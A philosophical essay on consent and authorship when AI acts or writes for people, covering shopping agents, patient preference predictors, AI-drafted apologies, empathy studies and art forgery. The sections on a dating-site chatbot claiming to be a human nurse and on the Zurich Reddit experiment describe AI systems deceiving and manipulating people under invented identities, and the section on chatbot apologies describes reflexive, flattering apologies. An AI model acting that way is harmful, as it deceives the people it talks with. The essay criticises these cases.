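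Doctors who cannot ask an unconscious accident victim for consent are right to operate because the operation serves her welfare and she would probably want it. But she has not consented, which is why they must ask her about the next operation once she wakes up.

### When an AI agent clicks "I accept"

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for a user. Suppose Priya asks one to book a hotel in Lisbon for at most €150 a night. It finds a room for €140, ticks the box accepting the hotel's terms, which rule out refunds, and pays. Priya never sees the terms.

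Most American states had a rule for contracts made by software long before today's AI agents existed. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Section 14 covers contracts between "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. The Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, lets two such programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI shopping agents can probably make binding purchases under this section.

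The drafters held that the intention needed for an agreement comes from the people who program and use the machine, not from the machine itself, and that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results. Priya's consent is therefore her own decision to send the agent shopping. The term "electronic agent" can mislead, because in law an agent is a person who acts for somebody else (the principal). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent is not an agent in this sense. It is closer to a vending machine, although it can make choices that a vending machine cannot, such as which hotel to book.

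This leaves open what Priya agreed to. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* asks whether acceptance happens when the user configures the agent or when the agent later clicks. If it happens at configuration, Priya accepted terms that neither she nor the agent had yet found. Section 14 does not settle this. It allows a contract to form without a human click but leaves the contract's content to ordinary contract law, so a court would still have to decide whether the no-refund clause was part of it.

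Priya authorised a booking, whereas the developer in the Hangzhou case had authorised no offers, so the question is how far her authorisation went. In ordinary agency law, an agent's authority covers what the principal asked for and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. Accepting a hotel's standard terms is incidental to booking a room, but joining its loyalty programme for €90 a year is not. But the hotel can see only a click from her account, and the law often protects people who reasonably rely on an appearance of authority that the principal created. Priya might have to pay the €90 and then try to recover it from the company that supplied the agent.

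American courts have considered whose act it is when an AI agent visits a website. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from Amazon's site, treating Perplexity as a visitor that needed Amazon's permission. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that an appeals court lifted the ban on August 4, because it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the tool's help.

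The appeals court relied on the fact that the assistant ran in a browser on the user's own computer. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, objects that many agents now run on their providers' servers, and proposes asking whom the agent was acting for. If it was carrying out the user's request, the provider should be presumed to share the user's permission. If the provider was using the visit for its own purposes, it should need its own permission. This is the better test for questions of consent, because where the software runs doesn't change what Priya decided.

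*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) goes further, arguing that people entitled to use a service should generally be free to send an AI agent in their place, because delegating is a way of exercising their own authority. Shops and websites can already stop customers from passing their access to a friend. The paper replies that the friend might gain something he would otherwise have paid for, while an AI agent wants nothing for itself. This is a fair reply about lost sales, but it is less convincing for a shop that earns money when human customers look at its advertisements. The shop's consent also matters.

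### What a person cannot hand over

A human agent may not delegate authority without the principal's express or implied permission, except for purely mechanical tasks. *Law at the Speed of AI* observes that this rule does not govern AI agents, since they are not agents in law, but that the reason behind it may apply to them with greater force. An AI agent can create others so quickly and in such numbers that nobody could review them. The paper proposes that the user's instructions state in advance whether, and for what, the agent may delegate, so that the principal's consent comes before any second agent exists.

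Asking Priya to approve every step would not work, because she would soon approve without reading. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that privacy rules usually treat consent as a single event, but one request to an AI agent can start a chain of actions across several services. The agent could instead ask only when it departs from its expected path, but the paper describes the choice of threshold as an open question.

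For some decisions, no instruction in advance is enough. Priya's agent can accept cancellation terms for her, but it cannot agree to sex on her behalf, however well it knows her tastes or however clearly she instructed it. She has to give permission herself at the time and be able to withdraw it at any moment. Consent to surgery is similar while she is able to decide. She can name somebody to decide for her if she loses that ability, but section 14 doesn't apply to signing a health care power of attorney, because that is a private act and the Act covers only business, commercial and government transactions. Delegation works well when people care about the result, such as having a room in Lisbon, but not when they care about making the decision themselves.

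### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

A patient who can no longer make decisions, and who appointed nobody to make them, cannot delegate them now. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a persistent vegetative state for six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue feeding her through a tube.

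In many countries her relatives are supposed to choose what she would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which relatives and other surrogates were wrong about the patient's wishes in roughly a third of cases. The task also causes them great distress. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical predictor that would use public surveys about treatment choices to infer a patient's wishes from traits such as age and gender. Critics replied that what most young women want is the wrong basis for deciding about S.

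Earp and colleagues would therefore further train a language model on material from the patient herself, such as emails, blog posts, medical records, past treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires about her values. Doctors and relatives could then ask it what she would probably want. It might predict that S, unlike most women of her age, would choose to continue the feeding. They also want it to estimate how sure she would be and how much she would want her family to decide.

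One objection is that a machine cannot appreciate a patient's reasons, so even its correct answers would not respect her autonomy. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives do not always appreciate those reasons either. If S's husband remembers her saying she would want tube feeding, doctors take that seriously even if he never understood why she would want it. This is a good reply if the predictor's role is to supply evidence, because evidence of a wish need not include the reasons for it.

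The philosopher Jakob Mainz raised the harder objection that people also care about how others work out their wishes. S might have wanted tube feeding but hated the idea of software inferring that from her emails. Earp and colleagues reply that people could choose in advance whether to have a predictor and what it may use. But someone who never wrote a living will may never fill in that form either, and many of the patients the predictor is meant for can no longer give the permission it needs. For patients who left no permission, Earp and colleagues list four options, from asking relatives to going ahead without consent, and take no position.

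Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, respond to further critics. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox worried that a model might fall back on the majority view in its original training data. Others pointed out that people present an edited version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues accept that the model's accuracy has to be tested by experiment. Nobody can check a prediction with the patient, so researchers have to ask healthy people about imagined illnesses and compare their answers with the model's predictions.

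Starke and colleagues have since built a similar predictor using other machine-learning methods. Its accuracy reached 70.6%, about the same as or better than usual estimates for relatives. If relatives are right two-thirds of the time, the predictor would be right for about four more patients in every hundred, though the figures come from different studies that asked different questions. Starke and colleagues did not test a language model trained on a person's own writing, and as of April 2026 Earp and colleagues had not finished testing a prototype of one.

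A predictor that was right every time would show what S would have chosen, but somebody else would still have to consent for her. Its answer deserves weight, as her husband's recollection does, because substituted judgment is meant to follow her values. The answer cannot settle whether her husband or her parents have the right to decide, and if a hospital treated it as her consent, nobody would be responsible for the decision.

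A prediction can become the patient's own choice. Two of the commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggested using the model to draft a living will while the patient can still read, correct and approve it. Approving the draft would be the most straightforward kind of adoption, and she could change any answer the model got wrong. This makes 70% accuracy much less worrying, provided she reads the draft carefully.

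### Deception about a deal-breaker

The identity of the other party can also matter to consent. Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, argued against a common view that lying about one's job or hair colour to get somebody into bed is only a minor wrong. The argument runs:

- Having sex with someone who has not validly consented is seriously wrong.
- A person deceived about a deal-breaker has not validly consented.
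- So deceiving someone into sex by hiding a deal-breaker is seriously wrong.

A deal-breaker is a feature of an encounter, including a fact about the other person, that makes someone unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead with it. Someone who pretends to admire a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation is not normally hiding a deal-breaker.

Dougherty supports the second premise with a case about a dog. Aisha wants to leave her Chihuahua in a friend's flat. She knows that he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him that the dog is a Great Dane, and he hands over the key. Aisha can't defend herself by saying that he agreed to let in her dog, because he agreed to a Great Dane. Dougherty explains this with his Intentions Thesis, that people waive only the rights they intend to waive. Each person decides which features matter, so it is no defence that other people would not have minded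 the Chihuahua.

Critics reply that the Intentions Thesis has implausible implications. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, use Dougherty's example of a woman who lets a friend store antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and she would have refused if she had known. On the Intentions Thesis her consent is invalid, though nobody lied. Dougherty accepts this and says that the friend, who had no reason to suspect anything, is blameless. But two near strangers after a good first date have strong reason to suspect that one of them is hiding something that would put the other off, such as a vote or an old insult. Bromwich and Millum calculate that they would have a duty to question each other for at least an hour. They agree with Dougherty that lies invalidate consent, but think this is because of how the deceiver controls the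 other person's decision.

In *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex*, Neil Manson also rejects the conclusion. He distinguishes weak deal-breakers from strong ones. A woman who avoids older men meets one who has dyed his hair and finds him funny and attractive. Had she known his age, she would have said no, but she might easily have changed her mind. A devout woman who would rather die than sleep with someone outside her religion would not change hers. Manson thinks only deception about strong deal-breakers undermines consent, and admits it is hard to say where the line falls. Jubb, in *Consent and Deception*, also defends treating some deceptions as more serious than others.

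### A companion chatbot that poses as a person

These theories disagree about dyed hair, but they mostly agree about a chatbot that passes for a human. Suppose Daniel meets "Elena" on a dating site. Over three months he tells her about his divorce, sends her intimate photographs and pays for a subscription that allows longer chats. Elena is a language model the site runs behind an invented profile. When he asks, it replies that she is a nurse in Leeds.

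Most people looking for a partner would treat the absence of any partner as a strong deal-breaker, so Manson and Dougherty would reach the same verdict. Bromwich and Millum would too, because the site lied. *Not What I Agreed To* asks whether the person got the act he agreed to or a different one. It allows people to keep some deal-breaking facts private from their partners, but Elena did not exist, so Daniel was not merely missing a private fact about her.

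We can explain why the company lacks Daniel's permission to have his photographs without a theory of deal-breakers. Manson describes someone who borrows a canoe by impersonating the owner's friend. The owner gave permission to the friend, so the impostor has none. Likewise, Daniel meant to give his photographs to a woman in Leeds, not to the company that stores them.

But not everything that happened to Daniel needed his consent. Dougherty, in *Deception and Consent*, defines non-consensual behaviour as behaviour for which somebody needs valid consent and lacks it. Nobody needs consent to send a reply on a dating site. The lie wronged Daniel in the conversations too, by wasting his affection and his time, but the site's behaviour was non-consensual only where it needed his consent, as it did to keep his photographs and his money.

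If an employee of the site had typed the same messages, Daniel would still have had no nurse and no prospect of meeting her. If Elena were real, liked him, and used a chatbot to improve her English, he might mind, but probably not enough to regret sending the photographs. An AI's involvement invalidates consent when it means that the person someone agreed to deal with is absent.

If the site had said clearly that Elena was an AI, Daniel could have consented to an AI companion, and some people do want one. Saying nothing would not have been enough, because a named profile on a dating site implies that a person is behind it, and Dougherty notes that silence can deceive when people expect to be told something. Whether the law requires a chatbot's operator to disclose this is a separate question.

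### The Koko trial

Koko is a service on which people in distress exchange short messages of support. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that it had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help with about 30,000 messages to about 4,000 people. There was still a person on the other side, who could send the model's draft, edit it or write their own reply. Recipients rated the messages written with AI higher than those humans wrote alone, and response times fell by half. But Morris wrote that the approach stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, and Koko withdrew it.

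Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without telling them. Morris replied that people had opted in to the feature and that nobody had been chatting with GPT-3 unknowingly. If that is right, the recipients had much of the information they needed, though it would still matter how plainly Koko explained this to people in distress.

If some recipients did not know, their consent was less clearly invalid than the consent in Daniel's case. They had asked for a message from another user, and another user had read the message and decided to send it. They might have been disappointed to learn that a machine drafted it, but still have agreed to receive it. The high ratings do not settle whether they would have agreed, since people were rating the messages and not the arrangement. The disappointment does not settle it either, because Morris did not report how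 many people felt it or whether they would have declined. Koko could have found out by asking them beforehand.

Agreeing to receive support is also different from agreeing to take part in a trial. Someone might be happy with AI-drafted messages and still object to a company comparing her reactions with a stranger's. That objection would apply equally to a trial comparing two kinds of human reply.

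### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich's experiment is a much clearer case. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has nearly four million members, people post opinions for others to argue against and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, describes how researchers posted AI-generated replies there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, they posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. According to a draft of the findings, the AI persuaded people at three to six times the rate of human commenters.

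The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators learned of the study only when the researchers told them afterwards, and said they would have refused permission. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but the lead researcher received a warning. Reddit threatened legal action.

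404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* describes another, a male rape victim who played down the trauma of his assault.

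If research assistants had typed the same 1,783 comments under the same identities, the forum's members would still have been subjects in an experiment they had not agreed to, and they would still have weighed the word of a rape victim who did not exist. Neither wrong depended on AI. Using AI added a further deception, because members had come to argue with people and a forum rule led them to expect this. It also made it practical to run dozens of false accounts at once.

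Researchers read the comments before posting them. That may have kept out false or cruel remarks, but no check could replace the members' own decision to take part.

According to the news site iAfrica, the researchers also falsely told the models in their instructions that Reddit users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". This could make a model more willing to help, but only the users could give that consent. In their draft, the researchers reported that no user had ever raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This shows how well the bots blended in, but not that users accepted them, since people cannot object to something they do not know about.

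The argument for secrecy is serious, because governments and fraudsters may already be using AI to sway opinion online, and people who know that they are talking to a bot may react differently. But the researchers could have recruited volunteers for a debate forum and told them that some participants would be AI systems, without saying which. The volunteers would have been on their guard, which might have lowered the measured effect, but they would have agreed to the uncertainty.

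### A face or a voice

A sexual deepfake is a fabricated image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. The consent that matters is that person's, not the user's or the audience's, and she may never have dealt with the maker. Making the image without her agreement wrongs her, whether the maker used an AI image generator, photo-editing software or a paintbrush. The use of AI gives her no grounds for complaint if she did agree, perhaps because she is a performer who sells such images. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images without consent, whether they were made with AI or by any other technological means.

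The same holds for voices. Ford's advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a commercial. She declined, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her, and in 1988 a US appeals court ruled that Midler could sue. Her refusal would have counted just as much against a cloned voice. The scope of consent matters too. A narrator who lets a publisher clone her voice for one audiobook has not agreed to its use in advertisements, and the publisher can't rely on a prediction that she would have accepted the fee.

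Some uses of a likeness don't need consent. A comedian may imitate a prime minister without asking, because people must be free to mock the powerful, and an AI-generated parody can have the same justification. That justification depends on the purpose of the imitation, not on the tool. AI has made deepfakes and cloned voices easy enough for a schoolchild to produce, which is a strong reason to police them more closely. A label saying that AI made an image may stop viewers from believing it, but it doesn't replace the consent of the person shown.

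## Apologies, condolences and art

When a widow gets a letter of sympathy from an old friend, she cares whether the friend wrote it. She values the letter because the friend stopped to think about her loss, not because she needs information from it or has to act on it. Her reason for caring who wrote it is expressive, since the writer's own feeling and effort are part of what she receives. Better wording from another source can't replace them, just as correctly predicting that someone would consent can't replace their consent.

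### When AI drafts an apology

Suppose Ruth tells Martin in confidence that she is having fertility treatment, and he repeats it at work. He asks a chatbot to write her an apology, reads the result and sends it unchanged. The message admits that he broke her confidence, says he is ashamed, and promises not to discuss her private life again.

By sending the message, Martin adopts its admission even though a chatbot wrote it, so Ruth can hold him to it and show it to anyone who says she is overreacting. But he has to understand what he is admitting. If the chatbot adds that he used her secret to make himself interesting, and he has never seen it that way, the sentence may be true but not yet his admission. The promise still binds him too, because a promise binds the person who makes it, whoever chose the words, just as a lease binds a tenant even if the landlord's lawyer drafted it.

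Regret is different, because although Martin may well feel ashamed, the chatbot would have produced the same sentence if he felt nothing. A clumsy letter that had obviously taken him an evening to write would have been some evidence of shame, whereas the polished one shows only that he wanted Ruth to have an apology.

Judge Tom Gilbert of New Zealand reasoned this way in February 2026 when sentencing a woman who had pleaded guilty to arson and other offences. LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT* reports that she had written one letter of apology to him and another for her victims. He asked two AI tools to draft a letter expressing remorse and concluded that hers were AI-generated, with small changes. ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI* reports that he did not criticise her for using AI, but said that a computer-generated letter "does not really take me anywhere"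 in judging whether remorse is genuine. He reduced her sentence by 5% for remorse, where her lawyer had asked for 10%. This seems right. The letters were weak evidence of remorse, but using AI was not evidence that she had none, since an offender who writes badly may be just as sorry as one who writes well.

Some philosophers think an AI-written apology is defective even when the regret is real. In *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, Battisti (2025) gives the example of Jamie, who pastes angry messages from a partner, Kia, into ChatGPT, then reviews and sends the replies it generates. The replies express what Jamie means better than Jamie could, and the quarrel ends. Battisti considers three explanations of what is wrong with this and finds each incomplete. Jamie may have hidden the use of ChatGPT, but Kia might still be unhappy if Jamie had been open about it. Jamie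 made little effort, but some people apologise well without much effort. Using ChatGPT may suggest indifference, but a poor communicator might turn to it because the relationship matters so much.

Battisti's own explanation is that partners owe each other some things that others can do for them and some that they must do themselves. If a man has promised his partner to mow the lawn, he can pay a gardener to do it, because only the result matters. But if her sister dies, he can't pay a psychologist to comfort her in his place, even one who would do it better. An apology is like comforting her, because the wrongdoer has to go through the thinking and feeling that produce it.

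This argument is persuasive if ChatGPT worked out what Jamie had done and why it hurt, but much weaker if Jamie had already worked that out and only wanted help with the phrasing. Battisti accepts that a partner may use AI to translate an apology, correct its grammar or ask questions that help him understand his feelings, and thinks that a friend who dictates the reply raises the same problem as ChatGPT. So what matters is whether the wrongdoer did the thinking. Recipients may judge more harshly. An article from the University of Guelph describes experiments in which people rated senders who openly used AI for love letters, wedding vows or apologies as less moral and less warm, but not those who used it for computer code or recipes.

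### When the chatbot itself apologises

Chatbots also apologise for their own mistakes. *Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, describes a user who opens a conversation by telling Microsoft's Copilot that a recent answer was wrong and cost him $130. Copilot generates a sympathetic apology with no information about what the answer was. Magnus and colleagues compare such apologies to a bank's recorded apology for a delay.

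They contrast these apologies with the philosopher Nick Smith's ideal of a categorical apology, which has twelve features. These include acknowledging the facts, being the one actually to blame, naming the moral principle at stake, feeling sorrow or guilt, and continuing to resist the temptation to reoffend. Copilot's message had almost none of these features. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, so their apologies are poor evidence that anything went wrong.

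Magnus and colleagues allow that better systems might apologise only for real errors, or give a credible sign that they will avoid repeating them. Such an apology would be a useful report on the system's reliability, but without any regret behind it. The user's $130 is a matter for Microsoft, which can look into the complaint, admit a fault and pay him back. A company doesn't feel regret either, but its apologies can still be worth having because it can admit the fault and make amends.

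### A card, a speech and an email from Vanderbilt

People often accept sympathy in words the sender didn't write. They know that the sender of a condolence card didn't write the printed verse. The sender remembered, chose the card, signed it and perhaps added a line, and the card accurately reflects that. Audiences also know that presidents use speechwriters. Peggy Noonan drafted Ronald Reagan's address after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, but Reagan delivered it himself and spoke for the country, as people wanted him to.

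On February 16, 2023, three days after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its community about the shooting. Two deans and a graduate student signed the email, and small print at the bottom described the text as a paraphrase from ChatGPT (Los Angeles Times, *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students*, 2023). One of the deans, Nicole Joseph, apologised the next day and called the use of ChatGPT "poor judgment" (Perrotta, *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*, 2023). She and another dean stepped back from their duties during a review. A student whose sister attended Michigan State told the student newspaper that the office had a computer write about community "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself" (reported in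 HuffPost).

Few people would have remembered the same words if an official had typed them. Prindle Institute's *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing* points out that university letters normally begin with someone finding similar letters and adapting them. It also argues that a human author would not have been enough, since students would be just as disappointed to learn that the university had paid a freelancer to sympathise with them. Even a message written by the right person can fail if it was written for someone else, as when someone sends a new partner the love letter he wrote for the last one.

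The Prindle Institute argues that working out how to express care is itself an act of care, which is missing when somebody else does the work. This explains why the Vanderbilt email seemed worse than a card. A card comes with a separate gesture, but the email was the whole gesture, and its message was that readers should reflect on the tragedy. The credit line meant that nobody was deceived, but it did not make up for the missing thought. The word "paraphrase" suggests that a person reworked the text, so someone may have put in more thought than critics assumed. But The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email* notes that the email did not mention any place at Vanderbilt where students could get support, which someone thinking about frightened students would probably have included.

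### The same sympathy under two labels

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) describes nine studies, with 6,282 participants, that tested how much it matters whether people think sympathy comes from a human or an AI. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written theirs.

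In the first study, 725 participants each described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote a reply, and then rated the reply. Those who believed a person had replied rated the reply as more empathic, by about a third of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.34). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed a person had replied would have given the higher rating roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% if this belief made no difference. On a measure of shared warmth and trust, the effect size was 0.43.

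Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a different AI model and found an effect of 0.47 among the 272 participants left after exclusions. Across their studies, Rubin and colleagues found that the difference came mainly from replies offering shared feeling and care. People who suspected that AI had helped their supposedly human correspondent also rated the reply lower, though Zhao's smaller sample did not show this clearly. In another of the experiments, according to Nautilus, 40% of people were willing to wait up to two years for a human reply.

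In real life, AI and human replies differ in wording as well as in label. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between a human reply and an AI reply, both truthfully labelled. In three studies with a total of 543 participants, people chose the human 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies higher, by more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale in the first two studies and by about 0.2 in the third, where the human replies came from a set that earlier researchers had selected for quality, some of them by trained crisis responders. So AI's better wording can outweigh the effect of its label on ratings, at least against average human replies, but people still tend to choose a human.

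### Whether the preference tracks something real

Participants in the human group of Rubin's studies wrongly believed that a person had replied to them, so their higher ratings came from that belief and not from any difference between the replies. But a mistaken belief can be about something that matters. A woman who treasures a letter forged in her late father's name is mistaken about who wrote it, but it is still reasonable for her to care whether he did.

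Perry, who co-wrote the study, argues in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026) that empathy predicts how the other person will behave later because it takes effort. According to *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), genuine empathy updates expectations about "closeness and future commitment" better than automated empathy does. The letter from the widow's friend is a sign that the friend will probably visit next month.

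The explanation works well for friends but not for Rubin's participants, who expected a single reply from a stranger. They may have been applying a habit that makes sense among friends, or they may simply have valued another person spending a minute on their trouble. That attention, which they did not get, would be worth a little even if the two never spoke again.

The case for AI comfort rests on how it affects the person who receives it. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, propose that AI expressions of empathy could improve people's welfare, and note that these expressions lack some human biases. The case is most convincing when no friend is available. Somebody who can't sleep at three in the morning may have only a chatbot to talk to, and may feel better for its reply while knowing that a machine wrote it. Falsely labelling the reply as human might comfort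 them more, but it would deceive them as the dating site deceived Daniel.

Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, object to judging artificial empathy by the attitudes of those who receive it. They argue that a parent's empathy is valuable even if the child doubts that it is genuine. This example supports sceptics of artificial empathy as much as its defenders, because by the same reasoning a user's belief can't make a chatbot's care real.

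### If AI systems had feelings

The difference that Rubin and colleagues measured depends on what people believe, so it would remain if an AI had feelings but nobody believed it did. Beliefs alone can shift such ratings. Tagesson and Stenseke cite an experiment in which people found an AI more empathetic after being led to think it had caring motives.

Suppose instead that a system did feel sympathy and its users had good reason to think so. There would then be less reason to treat its condolences differently from a person's, since somebody would be sorry for the widow. Some reasons would remain, however. A friend who sits with her gives up an evening, whereas a system that comforts a million people at once may give up nothing for any of them. Tagesson and Stenseke reply that a system could attach itself to one person and treat her as more important than anyone else. That would answer the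 objection, though most current chatbots are not built that way. A harder problem is that developers train chatbots to produce kind words, so the words would be much the same with or without the feeling. Users would need evidence of the feeling from outside the conversation.

Even if the chatbot that drafted Martin's apology had feelings and was sorry for Ruth, that wouldn't help Martin, because she wanted to know whether he was sorry. A human ghostwriter's feelings don't count as the sender's either.

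### Forgery and achievement

In art, the debate about origins began with forgeries. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch painting, announced the discovery of a masterpiece by Vermeer, *The Supper at Emmaus*. The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed in 1945 that he had made it. In *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965), the philosopher Alfred Lessing argued that the confession revealed no aesthetic defect. The colours and composition had not changed, so anyone who had found the picture beautiful had no reason to stop. Lessing thought the forgery lacked originality, because Vermeer had developed a new way of painting in the seventeenth century and van Meegeren merely reproduced it in the twentieth. He considered this a fact about art history, not about beauty.

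Denis Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* (1979) argues that a work of art is the end point of a performance, and that people who admire it are admiring what somebody did. If an engineer secretly speeds up a piano recording, listeners may praise the brilliant playing. The sound is unchanged when they find out, but the playing they praised never took place. On this view, a forgery is wrong in the same way, because it misrepresents the artist's achievement.

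In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman asked what counts as the work itself. In arts such as painting, which he called autographic, this depends on the object's history, so even a perfect copy of a Rembrandt is not the Rembrandt. Poetry is allographic, meaning that any copy with the right words in the right order is the poem. Goodman also argued that a difference in origin can matter even when a viewer can't see any difference between two pictures, because knowing about it gives her a reason to look harder, and she may learn to see what she now misses.

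Suppose a gallery shows a canvas that an AI system designed and a robot painted in the style of Vermeer. For Lessing, it is as beautiful as it looks and lacks only originality, which an AI picture in a new style might have. On Dutton's view, it is not a forgery if the gallery labels it honestly, but visitors need to reconsider what they are admiring. Vermeer needed years of practice to paint light on a wall as he did, and the system may have produced the effect in seconds, so the achievement belongs largely to whoever built the system or to whoever picked this image from thousands. Saying that a young painter had made the canvas by hand would misrepresent an achievement, even if the picture copied nobody. How Goodman's view applies depends on the medium. The canvas is a single object with a history, but an image file is more like a poem, because every exact copy is equally the work.

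Goodman's distinction implies that nobody can forge an AI-made poem about a mother's death by copying it out, but it gives little guidance on who should get credit for writing it. Someone could still present it as a lost poem by Keats, or as her own. For Lessing, neither false attribution would make its lines any worse. Dutton's account explains why readers might feel cheated. They might also object that they had taken the poem as an expression of one person's grief. This objection would weaken if the system had feelings, but it would not disappear unless the system had also lost someone.

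### When only the experience counts

Many critics have denied that any of this should affect how we judge a work. In *AI-aesthetics and the artificial author*, Arielli traces this view through the New Critics, who called it a fallacy to judge a text by its author's intention, and Roland Barthes, who announced the death of the author. A 1966 experiment gives the view some support. The engineer Michael Noll showed 100 people a Mondrian composition and a computer-generated picture in the same style. Only 28% identified the computer's picture, and 59% preferred it. Noll cautioned that his subjects had little artistic training and were used to technology, so artists might have reacted differently.

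Arielli's own view is that authors matter for some works and not for others. People enjoy a wallpaper pattern, background music or a formulaic detective story without wondering what its maker felt. They do wonder when they look at one of Jackson Pollock's drip paintings, and treating it only as a pattern reduces it to decoration. This seems a better account than saying that authors always matter or never do. Someone who only wants background music while cooking loses nothing if AI composed it.

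But performers can make other people's words their own. Prince wrote "Nothing Compares 2 U", but listeners respond to the feeling in Sinéad O'Connor's voice. A daughter does something similar when she reads an AI-written poem at her mother's funeral because it expresses what she feels. She chose the poem out of grief, even though its lines weren't written that way.

Prizes are a clearer case, because they honour authors as well as books. The Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods* reports that a critically acclaimed novel lost its eligibility for a French literary prize in September 2026 amid accusations that AI had written much of it. If the accusations are true, the organisers were right to exclude it, but critics can still stand by their praise of its prose.

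## What audiences should be told, and why

The organisers of the French literary prize could not have learned from the novel whether AI had written much of it, and they depended on the author to tell them. Authors don't have to tell readers everything about how they work, so we need an account of when they owe readers this information.

Suppose a walking club publishes a description of a mountain route on its website. An AI system generated the description from a map, and nobody in the club has walked the route. At one point the text tells walkers to wade across a stream. The club should disclose how it produced the description, because:

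- The way the club produced it bears on what readers should do. If nobody has seen the stream, they should allow for its being too deep to cross.
- Readers can't find this out for themselves, since the text reads like a walker's account.
- If the club says nothing, readers will predictably assume that somebody has walked the route.
- Telling them costs the club one sentence.
- People who can cheaply prevent their own conduct from misleading others about something important should do so.

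The same argument would apply if the club had copied the description from a fifty-year-old guidebook. The label "Nobody from the club has walked this route" would also help readers more than "AI-generated".

There is some evidence that readers cannot tell whether AI wrote a text and are misled when they are not told. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) tested how people judge the sender of a written message. Participants who heard nothing about AI judged the sender almost exactly as favourably as those told that the sender had written the message alone, although almost half of the participants had recently used AI for their own messages. When the researchers raised the possibility of AI use without confirming it, participants judged the sender as if there were only about a 19% chance that AI had written the message. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) found that people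 took signs of emotion as evidence of a human writer, and that such signs in AI-generated diabetes advice misled them.

### When there is no duty to tell

Someone who runs a spell-checker over a letter to the council need not mention it, because knowing would not change how the council judges the letter or acts on it. Sahebi and Montefiore (2026), in *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it*, point out that using the same software would matter at a spelling bee. Whether a fact is relevant therefore depends on the audience's purpose. Once a computer has checked a proof, a reader who wants to know only whether the theorem is true doesn't need to know who discovered it, but a committee awarding a prize for the theorem does.

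Audiences can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic without being told. *Something AI Should Tell You* (Fisher, 2024) gives the example of a synthetic image of a lettuce with the face of Liz Truss, the former British prime minister, which nobody would mistake for a photograph.

Not disclosing help is also harmless if the audience already expects that kind of help, as people do when a president gives a speech. Expectations about AI are changing unevenly. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive was*, employers already give cover letters less weight because so many applicants use AI. An applicant who doesn't mention using AI therefore misleads them less than she would have a few years ago.

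Disclosing AI use can also be a heavy burden. A man with dyslexia may have to reveal his condition to explain why he dictates his emails to an AI system. Sahebi and Montefiore imagine a woman who is too grief-stricken to write a eulogy for her friend, so she has AI write it and endorses the result. They think her silence about using AI is still a form of deception but may be permissible. None of this justifies lying to someone who asks directly.

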